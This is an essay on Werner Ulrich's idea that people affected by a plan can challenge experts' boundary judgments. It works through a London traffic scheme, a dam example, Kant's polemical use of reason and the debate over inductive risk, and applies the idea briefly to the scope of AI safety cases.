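# How People Affected by a Plan Can Challenge Experts on Boundary Judgments: Werner Ulrich's Argument and AI Safety Claims

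## Boundary judgments, experts and the people affected

In September 2024 Lambeth Council, in south London, began a trial that kept through traffic out of some residential streets in West Dulwich. The council wanted to reduce road danger and make the neighbourhood healthier, and it named the scheme and its web page *West Dulwich Street Improvements*. The BBC reported in *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful* that some residents and businesses did not consider it an improvement, arguing that the cars would move to congested roads at the edge of the zone and affect thousands of school and nursery children.

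The two sides could agree on every traffic count and still disagree about the scheme, because they differ over which streets and which people belong in the assessment. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist and philosopher, calls this kind of choice a boundary judgment. He argues that every expert conclusion depends on such choices and that expertise cannot justify them. If he is right, people who have to live with a plan can make sound objections to it without knowing what the experts know. He first made this argument about social planning, but it applies wherever specialists tell other people that something is good or safe enough for them, as AI developers now routinely do.

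Ulrich, born in Bern in 1948, studied with the systems theorist C. West Churchman at Berkeley, where he took a doctorate in 1980. His argument dates from his 1983 book *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning*, which he wrote while working with Churchman between 1976 and 1980, according to Elstob's review (1998). Churchman had wanted planners to take in ever more of the world until they could see the whole system that mattered. Ulrich thought this was hopeless as a practical standard and asked planners to be open about what they leave out. He went on to become the sort of expert his book is about, serving as chief evaluator of public health and social welfare for the canton of Bern in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the Lugano Summer School, a systems design programme he founded.

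### Boundary judgments, reference systems and selectivity

A boundary judgment is a choice, stated or not, about which facts, values and people count in a claim. In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, Ulrich uses "claim" broadly to include definitions of a problem, proposed solutions, measures of success and moral verdicts as well as assertions of knowledge. "This scheme is an improvement" is one example. Together, the boundary judgments behind a claim define its reference system, which is the only context the claim is meant to apply to.

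Ulrich uses "boundary judgments" to mean several conceptual boundaries, as distinct from a physical one such as West Dulwich has, with Croxted Road to the east and Norwood Road to the west. He says "judgments", as he explained in *Critically Systemic Discourse* (2001), to stress that people make them and other people can question them. The deputy High Court judge's ruling on the objectors' case, *West Dulwich Action Group v LB Lambeth* (Smith, 2025), contains some good examples. In the spring of 2023 the council aimed its consultation at the east side of Norwood Road and left out the west side, on the ground that the planned parking controls would by then apply only to the east. Its questionnaire asked on which days parking controls should operate if the council introduced them, but didn't allow the answer "none", although the judge noted that there was space elsewhere for general comments.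 Both are boundary judgments in Ulrich's sense because they are choices about whose views count and which views count.

Every claim has a reference system, so every claim is selective. Ulrich means both that a claim covers only part of what could matter and that it serves some people better than others. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) connects the two through action. Leaving something out of a plan on paper only makes the picture incomplete, but once people act on the plan, somebody has to bear the consequences of what the planners left out. Ulrich and Reynolds do not treat selectivity as a fault, since nobody can avoid it, but they do object when someone presents a claim as though it held without limits when it holds only within a reference system that person has not disclosed.

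People who assume different reference systems also tend to talk past each other. In the West Dulwich consultation, 67.5 per cent of respondents were "unhappy" or "very unhappy", but the two sides disagreed about what this figure measured. The objectors took it as a verdict on the scheme, while a council officer said in evidence that it recorded how people felt about whichever element of the proposals they were commenting on at the time.

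Other disputes seem to involve ordinary errors. For example, the council's equalities assessment stated that only a minority of those who completed the survey had failed to support some part of the scheme. Smith found this misleading even on the officer's reading of the figure. Anyone with the survey results could correct it without discussing boundaries. However, Ulrich extends the term "boundary judgment" to cover errors too. He holds that if planners agree that something matters but fail to take it into account, through ignorance or a mistake in reasoning, they have in effect excluded it from their reference system.

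This is partly right. In June 2024 the objectors gave the council a 53-page presentation with accident data, survey results and an analysis of what followed when the council suspended a similar scheme in nearby Streatham. Two highways officers received it by email, but the report to the decision-maker didn't mention it, and the judge concluded that the presentation had played no part in the decision. Perhaps nobody at the council decided that the material was irrelevant, but the effect was the same as if somebody had. Still, using "boundary judgment" this widely blurs the difference between choosing what matters and getting something wrong. It is much easier to believe that lay people are the experts' equals at choosing what matters than at spotting errors.

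### The triangle of facts, values and boundaries

Ulrich pictures facts, values and boundary judgments as the corners of a triangle. Anyone who changes one of them has to reconsider the other two.

This example deliberately simplifies the council's claim by limiting the reference system to the streets inside the zone. The council's own papers also listed Norwood Road as a "boundary road" that the scheme would affect. In the simplified version, the relevant facts are how many cars use the streets inside the zone, how fast they go, how often they crash and what the air is like, and the relevant values are the safety and quiet of the people who live or walk there. With this boundary, the scheme is an improvement if traffic falls and nothing else gets worse inside the zone.

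If the boundary is widened to include Norwood Road, with its hundred or more businesses, and the nearby schools, the measurements inside the zone stay the same but new facts become relevant: traffic on Norwood Road, the air outside the schools, and delivery times. The values also change, though less visibly. Inside the zone, "safer streets" was a sufficient standard because everyone stood to gain in roughly the same way. With the wider boundary, some people may gain at the expense of others, and an assessor needs a view on whether that is acceptable. Is it enough for total traffic to fall, or must no street end up worse off than before? A traffic survey can't settle that question, and the narrower boundary had kept it from coming up.

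One can start from the values instead. Suppose the trade of local shops matters as much as road danger. Then the assessor needs to know how customers travel and what they spend, and the reference system has to extend to wherever those customers live. The council responded to this concern by citing research which found that shoppers on foot can spend up to six times more than those who come by car. Somebody would have to investigate whether that finding holds for a butcher or a car repair shop in West Dulwich.

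Moving the boundary shows that "improvement" was true, if it was true, of a particular set of streets and under a particular idea of what makes a street better. It also makes the traffic on Norwood Road relevant, but it does not establish what that traffic is, so the objectors' forecast could still have turned out false.

### The involved and the affected

Ulrich also divides people by their part in a plan. The involved help shape it as its clients (the people it is for), decision-makers or experts. The affected bear its consequences without having shaped it. They can include future generations and, Ulrich adds, non-human nature. Neither can speak for itself, so somebody else has to argue its case.

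In West Dulwich, a council official made the decision under delegated powers, based on reports by other officers. The council had first formally consulted nine bodies, including the emergency services and the Road Haulage Association. Six did not reply and three had no objection. A residents' association had asked to be on the list, but the council kept to its standard list, which the judge held it was entitled to do.

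The line between the people involved in a plan and the people affected by it is less clear in practice than in the definition. Seven local businesses met with the council, which then moved a loading bay and a zebra crossing to suit them. They shaped the parking, but it would be odd to say that they shaped the decision to restrict traffic, so they were involved in one part of the plan and only affected by another. Ulrich and Reynolds allow for this by treating the categories as roles and letting one person hold several.

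The people affected by a plan may also disagree with each other. When the court later ordered the council to remove the scheme, a local group, Better Streets West Dulwich, told the BBC in *Lambeth LTN to be removed immediately, court rules* that the restrictions had made the area much safer for children and people walking and cycling. An objector who says "you have left us out" may be opposing what other affected people want.

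### Four groups of questions

To bring boundary judgments into the open, Ulrich devised a list of questions that he calls critical systems heuristics, a heuristic being an aid to discovery. They fall into four groups:

- **Motivation:** whom does the plan serve, what is it for, and by what measure would it count as an improvement?
- **Power:** who can decide, what do they control, and what lies outside their control?
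- **Knowledge:** whose expertise and experience count, and what do the planners rely on as a guarantee of success?
- **Legitimacy:** who speaks for those affected but not involved, and what protects them from having to accept the planners' view of the world?

The questioner asks each question twice, once about what is the case and once about what ought to be. On legitimacy in West Dulwich, the "is" answer might be that the people affected had a questionnaire, a drop-in session at a library and some meetings. The objectors' "ought" answer would include a place for residents' associations in the formal consultation. A gap between the two answers shows a boundary judgment that somebody could have made differently, but it does not prove that the planners chose wrongly.

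Pohl (2020), in *Emancipatory Boundary Critique*, a profile for the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences, presents the questions as a way for non-experts to uncover the assumptions in an expert's solution. The questions do not identify the correct boundary, and Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, denies that any method can. He holds that a community should decide which boundary to act on through a legitimate, democratic process. People can use the questions to examine their own plans, to reach an understanding with others, or to argue polemically against an opponent who will not disclose the choices behind a claim.

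### Safety cases and their scope

An AI developer who calls a system safe also makes a claim within a reference system. The fullest form of such a claim is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case's assurance scope is the harms, people, uses, settings and period that the claim covers.

An invented scope statement for a chatbot might read: "This safety case covers the risk that adults using our English-language chat app will obtain meaningful help in making a biological weapon during the six months after release." The statement limits the harm, the people, the type of use, the setting and the period. The developer has made no promise about anything else, such as someone who writes in Portuguese or another company's product built on the same model. The statement also leaves out a pensioner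 whom a swindler defrauds with the model's help, and who may never have used a chatbot. In Ulrich's terms, she is affected but not involved.

A narrow scope can be honest. The developer in the example has said what the claim covers, which "our model is safe" would not do, and the evidence may support only a claim about a single harm. The conclusion becomes misleading when somebody repeats it without the scope. However, even a complete scope statement leaves part of the reference system unstated. The developer does not say how much help counts as "meaningful", who chose that threshold, or why this harm took priority over fraud.

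A reader of a safety case might well want to object to choices like these, but usually hasn't trained a model or seen the full test results. The West Dulwich objectors, who won in May 2025, were better placed because they had a barrister, a detailed dossier and, by their own account, more than £50,000 from over 700 residents and businesses. They won on a narrow point. Smith found the traffic orders unlawful because the council had not considered the presentation. He did not rule on whether the scheme made the streets better, and he rejected the complaint about the area of consultation. The case shows that a court can make a public authority consider a well-prepared objection. Ulrich makes the bolder claim that people who lack the experts' knowledge, and have only a question about what the experts left out, can still raise an objection that the experts must answer.

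## What Ulrich means by a polemical use of boundary judgments

People who can only ask what the experts left out need a way to argue without knowing the answer. Ulrich found one in the *Critique of Pure Reason* by the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in a section on what Kant calls the polemical employment of reason. Kant's use of "polemical" is narrower and much politer than the everyday English sense of a fierce verbal attack.

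### Kant's defence of what nobody can prove

Kant has in mind disputes that no experience could settle, such as whether God exists and whether the soul is immortal. On Kant's view, reason alone cannot give us knowledge of anything beyond possible experience, so a believer cannot prove that there is a God. An atheist cannot prove that there is no God either, because he would have to show that a supreme being is impossible, which would also require knowledge beyond possible experience.

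The believer may therefore keep her belief without proving it. Kant defines the polemical employment of reason as the defence of a proposition against someone who denies it dogmatically, that is, as though he had proved it false. The defender answers *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". She admits that she might be wrong, but argues that "no one can assert the opposite with apodeictic certainty" (certainty beyond all possible doubt), or even show that the opposite is more likely. Kant compares her to someone who holds property under a doubtful title and can keep it because nobody will ever be able to prove the title illegal.

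Kant says that this defence holds *kat' anthropon*, against the person one is arguing with, and doesn't settle whether God exists. If the atheist stopped denying God's existence and only pointed out that the believer's proofs were bad, the believer could agree with him and go on believing. The atheist can also say *non liquet* back to her. Kant doesn't mind this, because he thinks that belief in God serves an interest of reason that atheism does not, and this decides between them.

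Kant did not want people to argue like this forever. Later in the section he says that there can properly be no polemic of pure reason, because each side can only attack the other's thesis and cannot establish its own. He likens such opponents to people in a state of nature, who fight until somebody arranges a truce. He argues that only a critique of reason can end the dispute, by acting as a court that decides what either side was entitled to claim. Reason's verdict, he writes, is simply "the agreement of free citizens", each of whom must be allowed to object, so the court's authority does not come from superior rank.

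### What Ulrich keeps and what he changes

Ulrich keeps the idea that someone can use an unproven proposition to challenge an opponent's certainty, but he applies it to planning instead of theology. In planning, the propositions nobody can prove are boundary judgments. Elstob explains that Ulrich also follows Kant in understanding a system as the totality of conditions on which a judgment depends. Nobody can survey all those conditions, so a planner who calls a scheme an improvement without saying for whom or by what measure is claiming more than anyone could justify.

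The scheme's opponents can make the same mistake. In his 1993 article *Some difficulties of ecological thinking, considered from a critical systems perspective*, Ulrich describes comprehensive understanding as an idea that we need but cannot realise, and warns that people who think they have realised it end up falsely claiming superior knowledge. He adds that the environmental movement does not always seem sufficiently aware of this danger.

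Ulrich also makes two important changes to Kant's idea of polemic. Kant's polemicist defends her own belief. Ulrich's challenges someone else's claim and need not have a settled view about what should replace it, which makes her more like the mere critic, whom Kant distinguishes from the dogmatic opponent he is answering. Kant then appeals to the interest of reason to break the tie between the believer and the atheist in the believer's favor. Ulrich has no equivalent tiebreaker, and he wants the planner and the objector to be on an equal footing.

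The parallel is weakest where planners can measure the things they deal with. Many observations bear on whether a road scheme reduces crashes, whereas none bear on whether the soul is immortal. A polemical objection therefore cannot challenge the measurements. It can challenge only the choice of what to measure and for whom, and only if expertise cannot settle that choice.

### The definition and its change of name

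Ulrich developed the polemical use in his 1983 book and later referred readers to pages 301 to 310. He returned to it in articles of 1987, 1993 and 2000 and restated it in 2001 and 2005. In the 2005 restatement, he says that anyone who has grasped the idea can always challenge a claim whose author has not declared the boundary judgments behind it. The objector has to make it obvious to the parties, and if necessary to a wider public, that some of the facts or values in the claim depend on an undeclared boundary judgment and that others might be just as relevant if somebody drew the boundary differently. She does not need as much information as the experts, because an "overtly tentative and subjective suggestion or question" is enough.

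In the 2001 version, Ulrich argues that nobody can justify a boundary judgment by appealing to superior theoretical knowledge, so an expert can't dismiss a rival judgment on the ground that its proposer lacks such knowledge.

By then Ulrich was calling the polemical use of boundary judgments "emancipatory boundary critique". In an online discussion in 2022, he explained that his 1983 book had called boundary critique in general "the critical employment of boundary judgments" and its use against others "the emancipatory employment of boundary judgments". He thought the old wording less handy but more precise. He also still used the word "polemical" in that discussion, where he recommended practising the "'polemical' (or emancipatory) employment" of boundary judgments.

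"Polemical" describes how the argument works, while "emancipatory" describes what Ulrich hopes it will do for people whose concerns the planners have ignored. Anyone can use the argument. If a residents' association says that a field is "vital to the community", a property developer could ask whether the community includes the people who are waiting for a house.

### A dam, step by step

In one of Ulrich's examples, an engineer tells the inhabitants of a valley that a planned dam will benefit all of them economically. A reader named Christian recalled the example in the 2022 discussion. In his version, somebody asks the engineer how he knows how the financial benefits will be distributed among the inhabitants. The engineer doesn't know, but has assumed a distribution. Ulrich replied that Christian had captured the spirit of boundary critique as succinctly as anyone, including Ulrich himself.

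Ulrich does not number the steps of a challenge in his 2005 account, but his description implies an order. With some invented details, the dam would go like this:

1. Find a claim that somebody has stated without limits. The engineer says that everyone will gain. If he had said that the dam would raise the valley's total income, and that he could not tell who would receive it, there would be much less to challenge.
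2. Name a boundary judgment beneath the claim. "Everyone" treats the inhabitants as a single beneficiary with a single income. This is a choice about whom to count and how, and nothing the engineer knows about rivers or concrete made it for him.
3. Offer an alternative, openly, as one's own view. A tenant farmer might say, "I would only call it an improvement if the families who rent their land were no worse off." She isn't predicting that they will be worse off, and she isn't saying that everybody must accept her standard.
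4. Show that the relevant facts or values change. With the tenant's boundary, the valley's total income no longer answers the question. It matters who owns the land that the dam will irrigate, what will happen to rents, and how many jobs will remain once the workers have finished building.
5. Ask the proponent to justify the choice or limit the claim. The engineer can explain why total income is the right measure here, or he can stop saying "everyone".

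Some arithmetic shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose the valley has 100 households, of which 20 own land. If the dam brings each landowning household $1,000 a year and costs each of the other 80 households $100 a year in higher rent, the valley gains $20,000 − $8,000 = $12,000 a year. The average household gains $120, but four in five are poorer. The engineer's total could be entirely correct. The tenant can make her point without any figures, because she only needs the people in the room to notice that the total can rise while most households lose.

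The engineer might have a good answer, for example that the law obliges the dam's owner to compensate every tenant in full, so he meant "everyone" literally. Or he might refuse to discuss it, and the audience would learn that he has made a claim he will not explain. Either way, he can no longer take his boundary for granted. Ulrich asks only this of the challenge at this point, and whether the claim has then lost its support is a separate question.

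The original question to the engineer, "How do you know who will get the money?", is partly a request for evidence, which an economist with a good household survey could provide. It also raises a boundary judgment that the survey could not settle, about whether a plan that makes some people richer and others poorer should count as a benefit to the valley.

The way Christian runs the exercise at workshops helps separate the two. The questioner asks the "is" question first, lets the expert finish a solid answer, and only then asks the "ought" question. Christian reports seeing some mischief in the questioners' eyes when they reach the second question.

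### A new crop in Guyana

Ulrich's other example comes from the North Rupununi district of south-west Guyana. He wrote his 2005 introduction for the website of a research project on land use there. In the example, specialists plan to introduce a new crop or farming method and say it will benefit local people by giving them a new way to make a living. Ulrich suggests that people who feel overlooked ask two questions instead of arguing about the consequences as if they knew better than the specialists.

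In one of them, the speaker says she is not sure who in the region will have the means and skills to adopt the new method, and asks whether this means the plan will serve only those who do. Ulrich calls this an emancipatory use of the "client" question, the question of whom a plan serves. It divides "local people" into those who can take up the crop and those who cannot. A specialist who has only measured yields per hectare now needs to find out how many families can afford the seed and tools. The value at stake also changes, because the plan might raise the district's output while widening the gap between richer and poorer farmers.

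The question does suggest a conclusion that the speaker has not supported. If almost everyone has the means, or if the farmers who adopt the crop hire their neighbours at good wages, the plan will serve more people than she implies. But opening with "I am not sure" protects her. If she had said that the plan would only help the rich, she would have made a forecast, and the specialists could have asked for her data.

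The other question is whether local people will want the opportunity at all, or will feel that this way of earning a living is not part of their cultural heritage. Ulrich classes this as a "worldview" question. Even if every number in the specialists' report is correct, a new source of income may not be an improvement for people who do not want to live from it. An agronomist has no special authority on this question, and a farmer from the district probably knows much more than he does about what her neighbours would want. The example therefore shows that her objection can draw on a different kind of knowledge from his, not that someone wholly ignorant can make a good objection.

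The speaker in the "worldview" question calls the local people "they", which suggests a spokesperson, perhaps from a charity or a village council. A spokesperson also draws a boundary when she decides whose heritage she is talking about. Younger villagers might be glad to have a new crop to sell.

Pohl reuses the "client" question as an example of a usable challenge. Terms such as "witness" and "guarantor" in Ulrich's checklist may be hard to understand, so Pohl advises non-experts to prepare concrete questions about the particular plan before they meet the expert. The discussion needs at least one expert and one non-expert, with a moderator for larger groups. Pohl goes further than Ulrich's two questions. He holds that the people who will bear the consequences must both discuss the underlying assumptions and decide on them, whereas the speaker in Guyana has only asked the specialists to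 look again.

### Four forms of challenge

Ulrich and Reynolds distinguish four forms of challenge. They drew up these forms for the same project in Guyana, where they also tried the boundary questions with local participants. They list challenge last among the four uses of the questions, after describing a vision, assessing the present situation and reframing it, because they consider it more advanced. Its guiding question is "Don't you claim too much?" The examples below apply the four forms to the crop plan.

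| Form | What an objector might say | What she would then have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | "I would count the young people as beneficiaries, and I don't see them in this plan." | That the plan omits them |
| Doubt | "I wonder whether a good first harvest guarantees success. What if you ignore the price of seed?" | That the price of seed could matter |
| Contradiction | "If the plan is for farmers who already have money, it will do the wrong thing, because they need help least." | The reason she gives after "because" |
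| What-if | "What if we counted people who have farmed here all their lives as experts?" | Only that this is a real option |

The what-if question comes closest to Kant's *non liquet* because it commits the objector to the least. She commits herself to the most when she contradicts the planners, because she then asserts that they chose the wrong boundary and gives a reason, rather than saying only that another boundary is possible. That may well be the better argument, but it is not strictly polemical. If her reason is factual, such as a claim about which farmers need help, she may end up debating a specialist on his own subject.

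### Symmetry of critical competence

Ulrich calls the result a "symmetry of critical competence", a term he traces to his 1993 article. It means that experts and lay people are equally able to question boundary judgments, even if they don't know equally much about dams or crops. According to Ulrich, this skill requires no knowledge or powers of argument beyond what most ordinary people have.

In the dam example, the symmetry holds for boundary judgments but not for engineering questions. If the tenant says that the dam wall is too thin, the engineer can prove her wrong with a calculation. If she says that she would count the tenants separately, he may disagree, but he cannot show that she has made an engineering mistake. He has the same right to question her, and might ask why she counts only the valley's tenants and not the town downstream, where a clinic has waited years for reliable electricity.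 She would then have to explain her boundary or limit her claim, even if she is poor or has been badly treated.

Ulrich's claims for this symmetry are fairly modest in places. In 2005 he speaks of a "gain" in symmetry, and he attributes the ability only to people who have understood what boundary judgments are, which not everybody has. In the 2022 discussion, he said that nobody should leave school without a basic understanding and practice of boundary critique, which implies that people can learn the ability but many may not have it yet.

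### Reflection, abuse and counter-experts

People can also use the same boundary questions to criticize themselves. An engineer who asks himself who will gain from the dam, and then rewrites his presentation, is doing what Ulrich calls reflective practice. Ulrich prefers this form of boundary critique. In his 2005 list of the tasks involved, challenging other people comes fifth and last, after trying to reach mutual understanding. He says it may become necessary when some of the parties take their boundary judgments for granted or try to impose them. But if reflection were the only form, Ulrich argues, boundary critique would amount to an appeal to the goodwill of whoever is in charge. The polemical use is for people who cannot count on that goodwill.

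It also differs from an attack on the expert's character or motives. "You only say that because the dam company pays you" may be true, but the audience still doesn't learn who will gain from the dam. Ulrich says an assumption can stay hidden because the person making it doesn't see it, is aware of it but takes it for granted, or conceals it on purpose. A boundary challenge works the same way in all three cases, so the tenant doesn't have to find out which one applies to the engineer. Ulrich thinks that people who argue this way can stop accusing each other of being irrational and at least agree about why they disagree. Kant treated the sceptic David Hume similarly. He thought Hume's attack on belief in God was mistaken, but he called Hume blameless in character and told readers to fight such opponents only with reason.

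Ulrich himself sometimes accuses people of choosing boundaries to serve their own ends. In the 2022 discussion he writes about "irresponsible" agents who define the relevant context opportunistically, so that the facts and values they consider will suit their purposes. Some agents certainly do this, but a boundary that suits the engineer's employer is not evidence that the engineer chose it for that reason. The challenge is also stronger without the accusation, because he cannot answer it by insisting that he was sincere.

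Hiring a counter-expert is a different strategy. The West Dulwich objectors had a barrister and a dossier of accident data, which let them dispute the council's case on its own terms. That is expensive, and it leaves the public watching two sets of specialists disagree. Ulrich expects powerful organisations to pay for plenty of experts and lawyers, but he thinks these specialists lose their advantage once everyone can see that they rely on boundary assumptions their expertise cannot justify. However, a boundary question can't replace a counter-expert when the fault lies in the calculation. For example, the villagers need a hydrologist if the engineer has got the river's flow wrong.

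### Arguing under unfair conditions

Ulrich developed his model partly in response to Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who tied the validity of a claim to the agreement that people would reach in a fair discussion. In Habermas's ideal speech situation, influence, power and skill are equally distributed, and everyone relies only on the force of the better argument. Habermas used this ideal to define the conditions under which an agreement could support a claim's validity, though he did not suppose that real meetings satisfy them.

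Ulrich sympathises with this but sees three obstacles to putting it into practice. People seldom reach consensus. When they do, their agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the discussion came close to the ideal. And even a perfectly fair discussion would have to stop before the participants had justified every assumption or foreseen every consequence, so it would still rest on boundary judgments. Ulrich therefore gives up trying to validate claims through discussion and uses it only to expose what they leave unjustified. He calls this a "critical turn". Elstob reads it as freeing Ulrich from having to provide a theoretical foundation for rational discussion, as Ulrich says Habermas must.

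Suppose the engineer chairs the village meeting, speaks the official language better than anyone else there, and decides when the meeting ends. If the villagers eventually agree, Habermas's theory gives no reason to treat their agreement as support for the dam, but it also gives the tenant little to say during the meeting. Ulrich's model lets her ask her question even in this unfair meeting, and the question is as good as it would be in a fair one. She cannot use it to show that her own boundary is right, only to cast doubt on the engineer's answer, whereas Habermas's ideal discussion could in principle end with a justified answer.

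Ulrich is right that his model "need not assume ideal conditions of rationality", but it does need some conditions. The tenant has to hear about the meeting, she has to be able to speak without losing her lease, and somebody listening has to care whether the engineer can answer. When a commenter raised the case of organisations that don't respond, Ulrich conceded that some of them listen to arguments only when ignoring those arguments starts to hurt them. For those organisations he accepts public shaming as a second-best option, "not nice but effective", provided that it has democratic legitimacy.

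## Whether expertise can justify a boundary

The tenant's question troubles the engineer only if he cannot answer it by pointing to his training. Ulrich thinks he cannot. As a numbered argument, his reasoning runs:

1. Every expert conclusion depends on boundary judgments.
2. Boundary judgments contain value choices.
3. Expertise gives nobody special authority over value choices.

So when it comes to boundary judgments, Ulrich concludes, experts and lay people "meet as equals".

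The conclusion follows in full only if boundary judgments consist only of value choices, but they could also contain factual assumptions. A surgeon's advice to operate, for example, includes a view about which risks are worth taking, but it also relies on a great deal of medical knowledge, and her patient isn't her equal on the medical questions.

### Does every expert conclusion depend on boundary judgments?

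Ulrich's best support for this premise comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held in 1878 that our whole conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects. If calling a dam "beneficial" makes a claim about everything that will follow from building it, no engineer can justify that claim in full. The engineer has to stop tracing effects somewhere, and choosing where to stop is a boundary judgment.

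Plain measurements seem to be an exception. "The river carried two million tonnes of silt past the bridge last year" doesn't seem to depend on which people the speaker counts. The speaker had to choose a bridge and a year, but has told us which. Ulrich's argument doesn't need to cover such cases. He refers to claims "with a practical intent" when he explains the triangle of facts, values and boundaries, and people seldom need to challenge a measurement until somebody uses it to recommend something.

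Ulrich's wide definition of a boundary judgment, which includes errors as well as choices, causes more trouble. In its most general form, which he gave in 2022, any gap in a claim's justification amounts to leaving out something relevant. An engineer who misplaces a decimal point has therefore made a boundary judgment. This definition makes the first premise certainly true, because no expert conclusion is completely justified, but it also makes it very hard to believe that experts and lay people are equal.

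A British publicity exercise shows why. On 17 July 1984 the Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, said on television that people who weren't convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything. Collins and Evans (2002) report in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that other experts noticed the wagon under the flask had no wheels and there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the blow worse, and rails could have pierced the flask.

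In Ulrich's wide sense, the board had drawn a boundary that left out the wheels and the rails. Television viewers were less able than experts to find it. A viewer could reasonably have asked whether a real accident would resemble the test, but she couldn't have judged which omissions mattered. Lay viewers can also be too quick to judge a test a failure. In December of the same year, two American agencies crashed a remotely controlled airliner to test a fuel meant to make fires less likely. The public saw a huge blaze and concluded that the fuel had failed. Experts pointed out that a steel pylon had entered one of the engines, that the crash was more severe than the agencies had planned, and that some passengers could have escaped.

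One might defend the wide definition by arguing that lay people can find experts' factual mistakes as well. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend came close to this. Brown's *Against Expertise* describes one of Feyerabend's favourite examples, the skilled trial lawyer who understands expert testimony as he hears it and exposes its weak points. Brown counters with Bruno Latour's argument that a critic who keeps disputing a laboratory result will eventually need a laboratory of her own. Trial lawyers also have time to prepare and money to pay advisers. Even if Feyerabend is right, his lawyer succeeds by learning a good deal about the subject, which Ulrich promises the objector she need not do.

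Ulrich also makes a weaker claim, that everyone can question other people's boundary judgments "with equal right". The crash tests are consistent with this, because a viewer has as much right as a physicist to ask about the wheels. But she has the same right to ask whether somebody has added up a column of figures correctly, so the claim doesn't set boundary judgments apart from anything else an expert does.

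The argument works better if "boundary judgment" means only a choice about what matters. An omission is such a choice, rather than an error, if the expert would still make it after learning all the relevant facts. A tester who wanted a realistic crash and forgot the wheels would put them back once told. (If he took them off to get a better result, that is deception, and it still took an expert to catch it.) An engineer who counts only the valley's inhabitants, because the valley's council hired him, could know everything about the town downstream and still leave it out. Under this narrower definition, Ulrich can no longer claim that every expert conclusion contains a boundary judgment, but most recommendations still do, because somebody has to decide whom they are for.

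### Do boundary judgments contain value choices?

Counting one group of people and leaving out another is plainly a value choice. Philosophers who defend the argument from inductive risk hold that a scientist also makes one when she decides she has enough evidence, although that decision looks purely technical.

Inductive risk is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion when the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, although evidence never completely verifies one. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

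A small calculation makes this more exact. Suppose a hydrologist has to report whether a dam will damage harvests downstream, and she thinks that the probability of damage is *p*. If she reports "no damage" and is wrong, the farmers suffer a loss *H*. If she reports "damage" and is wrong, the government delays a useful dam at a cost *D*. On average, "no damage" is the less costly report when

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

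If the farmers' loss is nine times as bad as the delay, she should report "no damage" only when the probability of damage is below 10 per cent, but if the delay is nine times as bad as the loss, she should report it whenever the probability is below 90 per cent. At a probability of 30 per cent, she would therefore report damage in the first case and "no damage" in the second, on the same evidence. She can't use hydrology to decide how bad a lost harvest is compared with a late dam.

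In the formula, *H* becomes zero when the farmers fall outside the reference system. The threshold then rises to 100 per cent, and she can report "no damage" unless she is certain that there is damage. The decision not to count the farmers therefore lowers the standard of evidence without anyone openly doing so.

Heather Douglas took up the argument in 2000 and developed it in a 2009 book. As Brown explains, she points out that scientists, throughout their work, make claims that go beyond their evidence, and that they have the same responsibility as anyone else to consider what their mistakes could do to other people. Brown adds that similar reasoning applies to the questions scientists ask and the concepts they use to frame their data. This brings the argument closer to Ulrich's, since a research question determines much of what a study will leave out.

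Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists can avoid these decisions by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. He gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as an example. The hydrologist can report a 30 per cent probability of damage, rather than "damage" or "no damage", and let the government and the farmers argue about *H* and *D*.

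Rudner had already seen a difficulty with replies of this kind. "The probability is 30 per cent" is also a claim that goes beyond the evidence, so the hydrologist still has to decide whether she is sure enough to make it. This seems to do little damage to the reply, because she could report a range from 20 to 40 per cent, or a wider one, and if the range is wide enough she may have little left to decide.

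Brown's other objection is harder to answer. By the time the hydrologist reports a probability, she has already decided which hypothesis to test and how. Readers can see from her range how uncertain she is about harvests, but not that she never looked at the fishery. Careful wording about harvests can't make up for that omission unless she also says that she left the fishery out.

Betz's ideal concerns how findings are justified, so he can agree that values guide the choice of questions, and Ulrich's second premise requires little more than that. Betz's advice also fits Ulrich's view fairly well, because Ulrich counts a claim's limitations among its most important qualities, and a scientist who reports a range instead of a verdict discloses some of them.

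The premise has exceptions. An engineer can ignore the moon's pull on a mountain river because it makes no difference to anything that anybody could care about. Arguably this is still a value judgment, since it assumes that people don't care about movements of water too small to measure, but nobody will dispute it. The value judgment becomes worth arguing about as the neglected effect gets larger.

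### Does expertise give any authority over value choices?

Many philosophers who accept the inductive risk argument conclude that experts must make value choices themselves, because they cannot hand over neutral facts for others to weigh. Ulrich wouldn't welcome this conclusion. Brown, who has defended it and calls it a near consensus among those philosophers, gives the further reason that perhaps only experts know enough to foresee the consequences of a mistake and weigh them properly.

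Foreseeing a plan's effects and weighing them are different skills, however. The hydrologist probably knows better than the farmers how likely the damage is, how far it would spread and how long it would last. She should tell them, because people make poor choices when they misunderstand what will happen. But she could know all this and have no better idea than they do how much a harvest is worth compared with electricity. Having to make that choice doesn't make her good at it. Douglas doesn't want scientists to make such choices unsupervised either. She argues that a science with both authority and full autonomy would be intolerable, because a society whose values differed from its scientists' would have to accept their conclusions with no recourse.

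Experts also seem to reason much as other people do when their own families are at stake. Fischer's *Citizen Deliberation and the Problem of Expertise* describes a test in which the researcher Sandman asked experts to imagine circumstances outside their control and to think as fathers instead of as engineers or businessmen. The technical evidence no longer satisfied them, and they wanted to know more about the social processes behind it. One exercise can't prove much, but it suggests that technical training doesn't replace a person's ordinary way of deciding what is acceptable.

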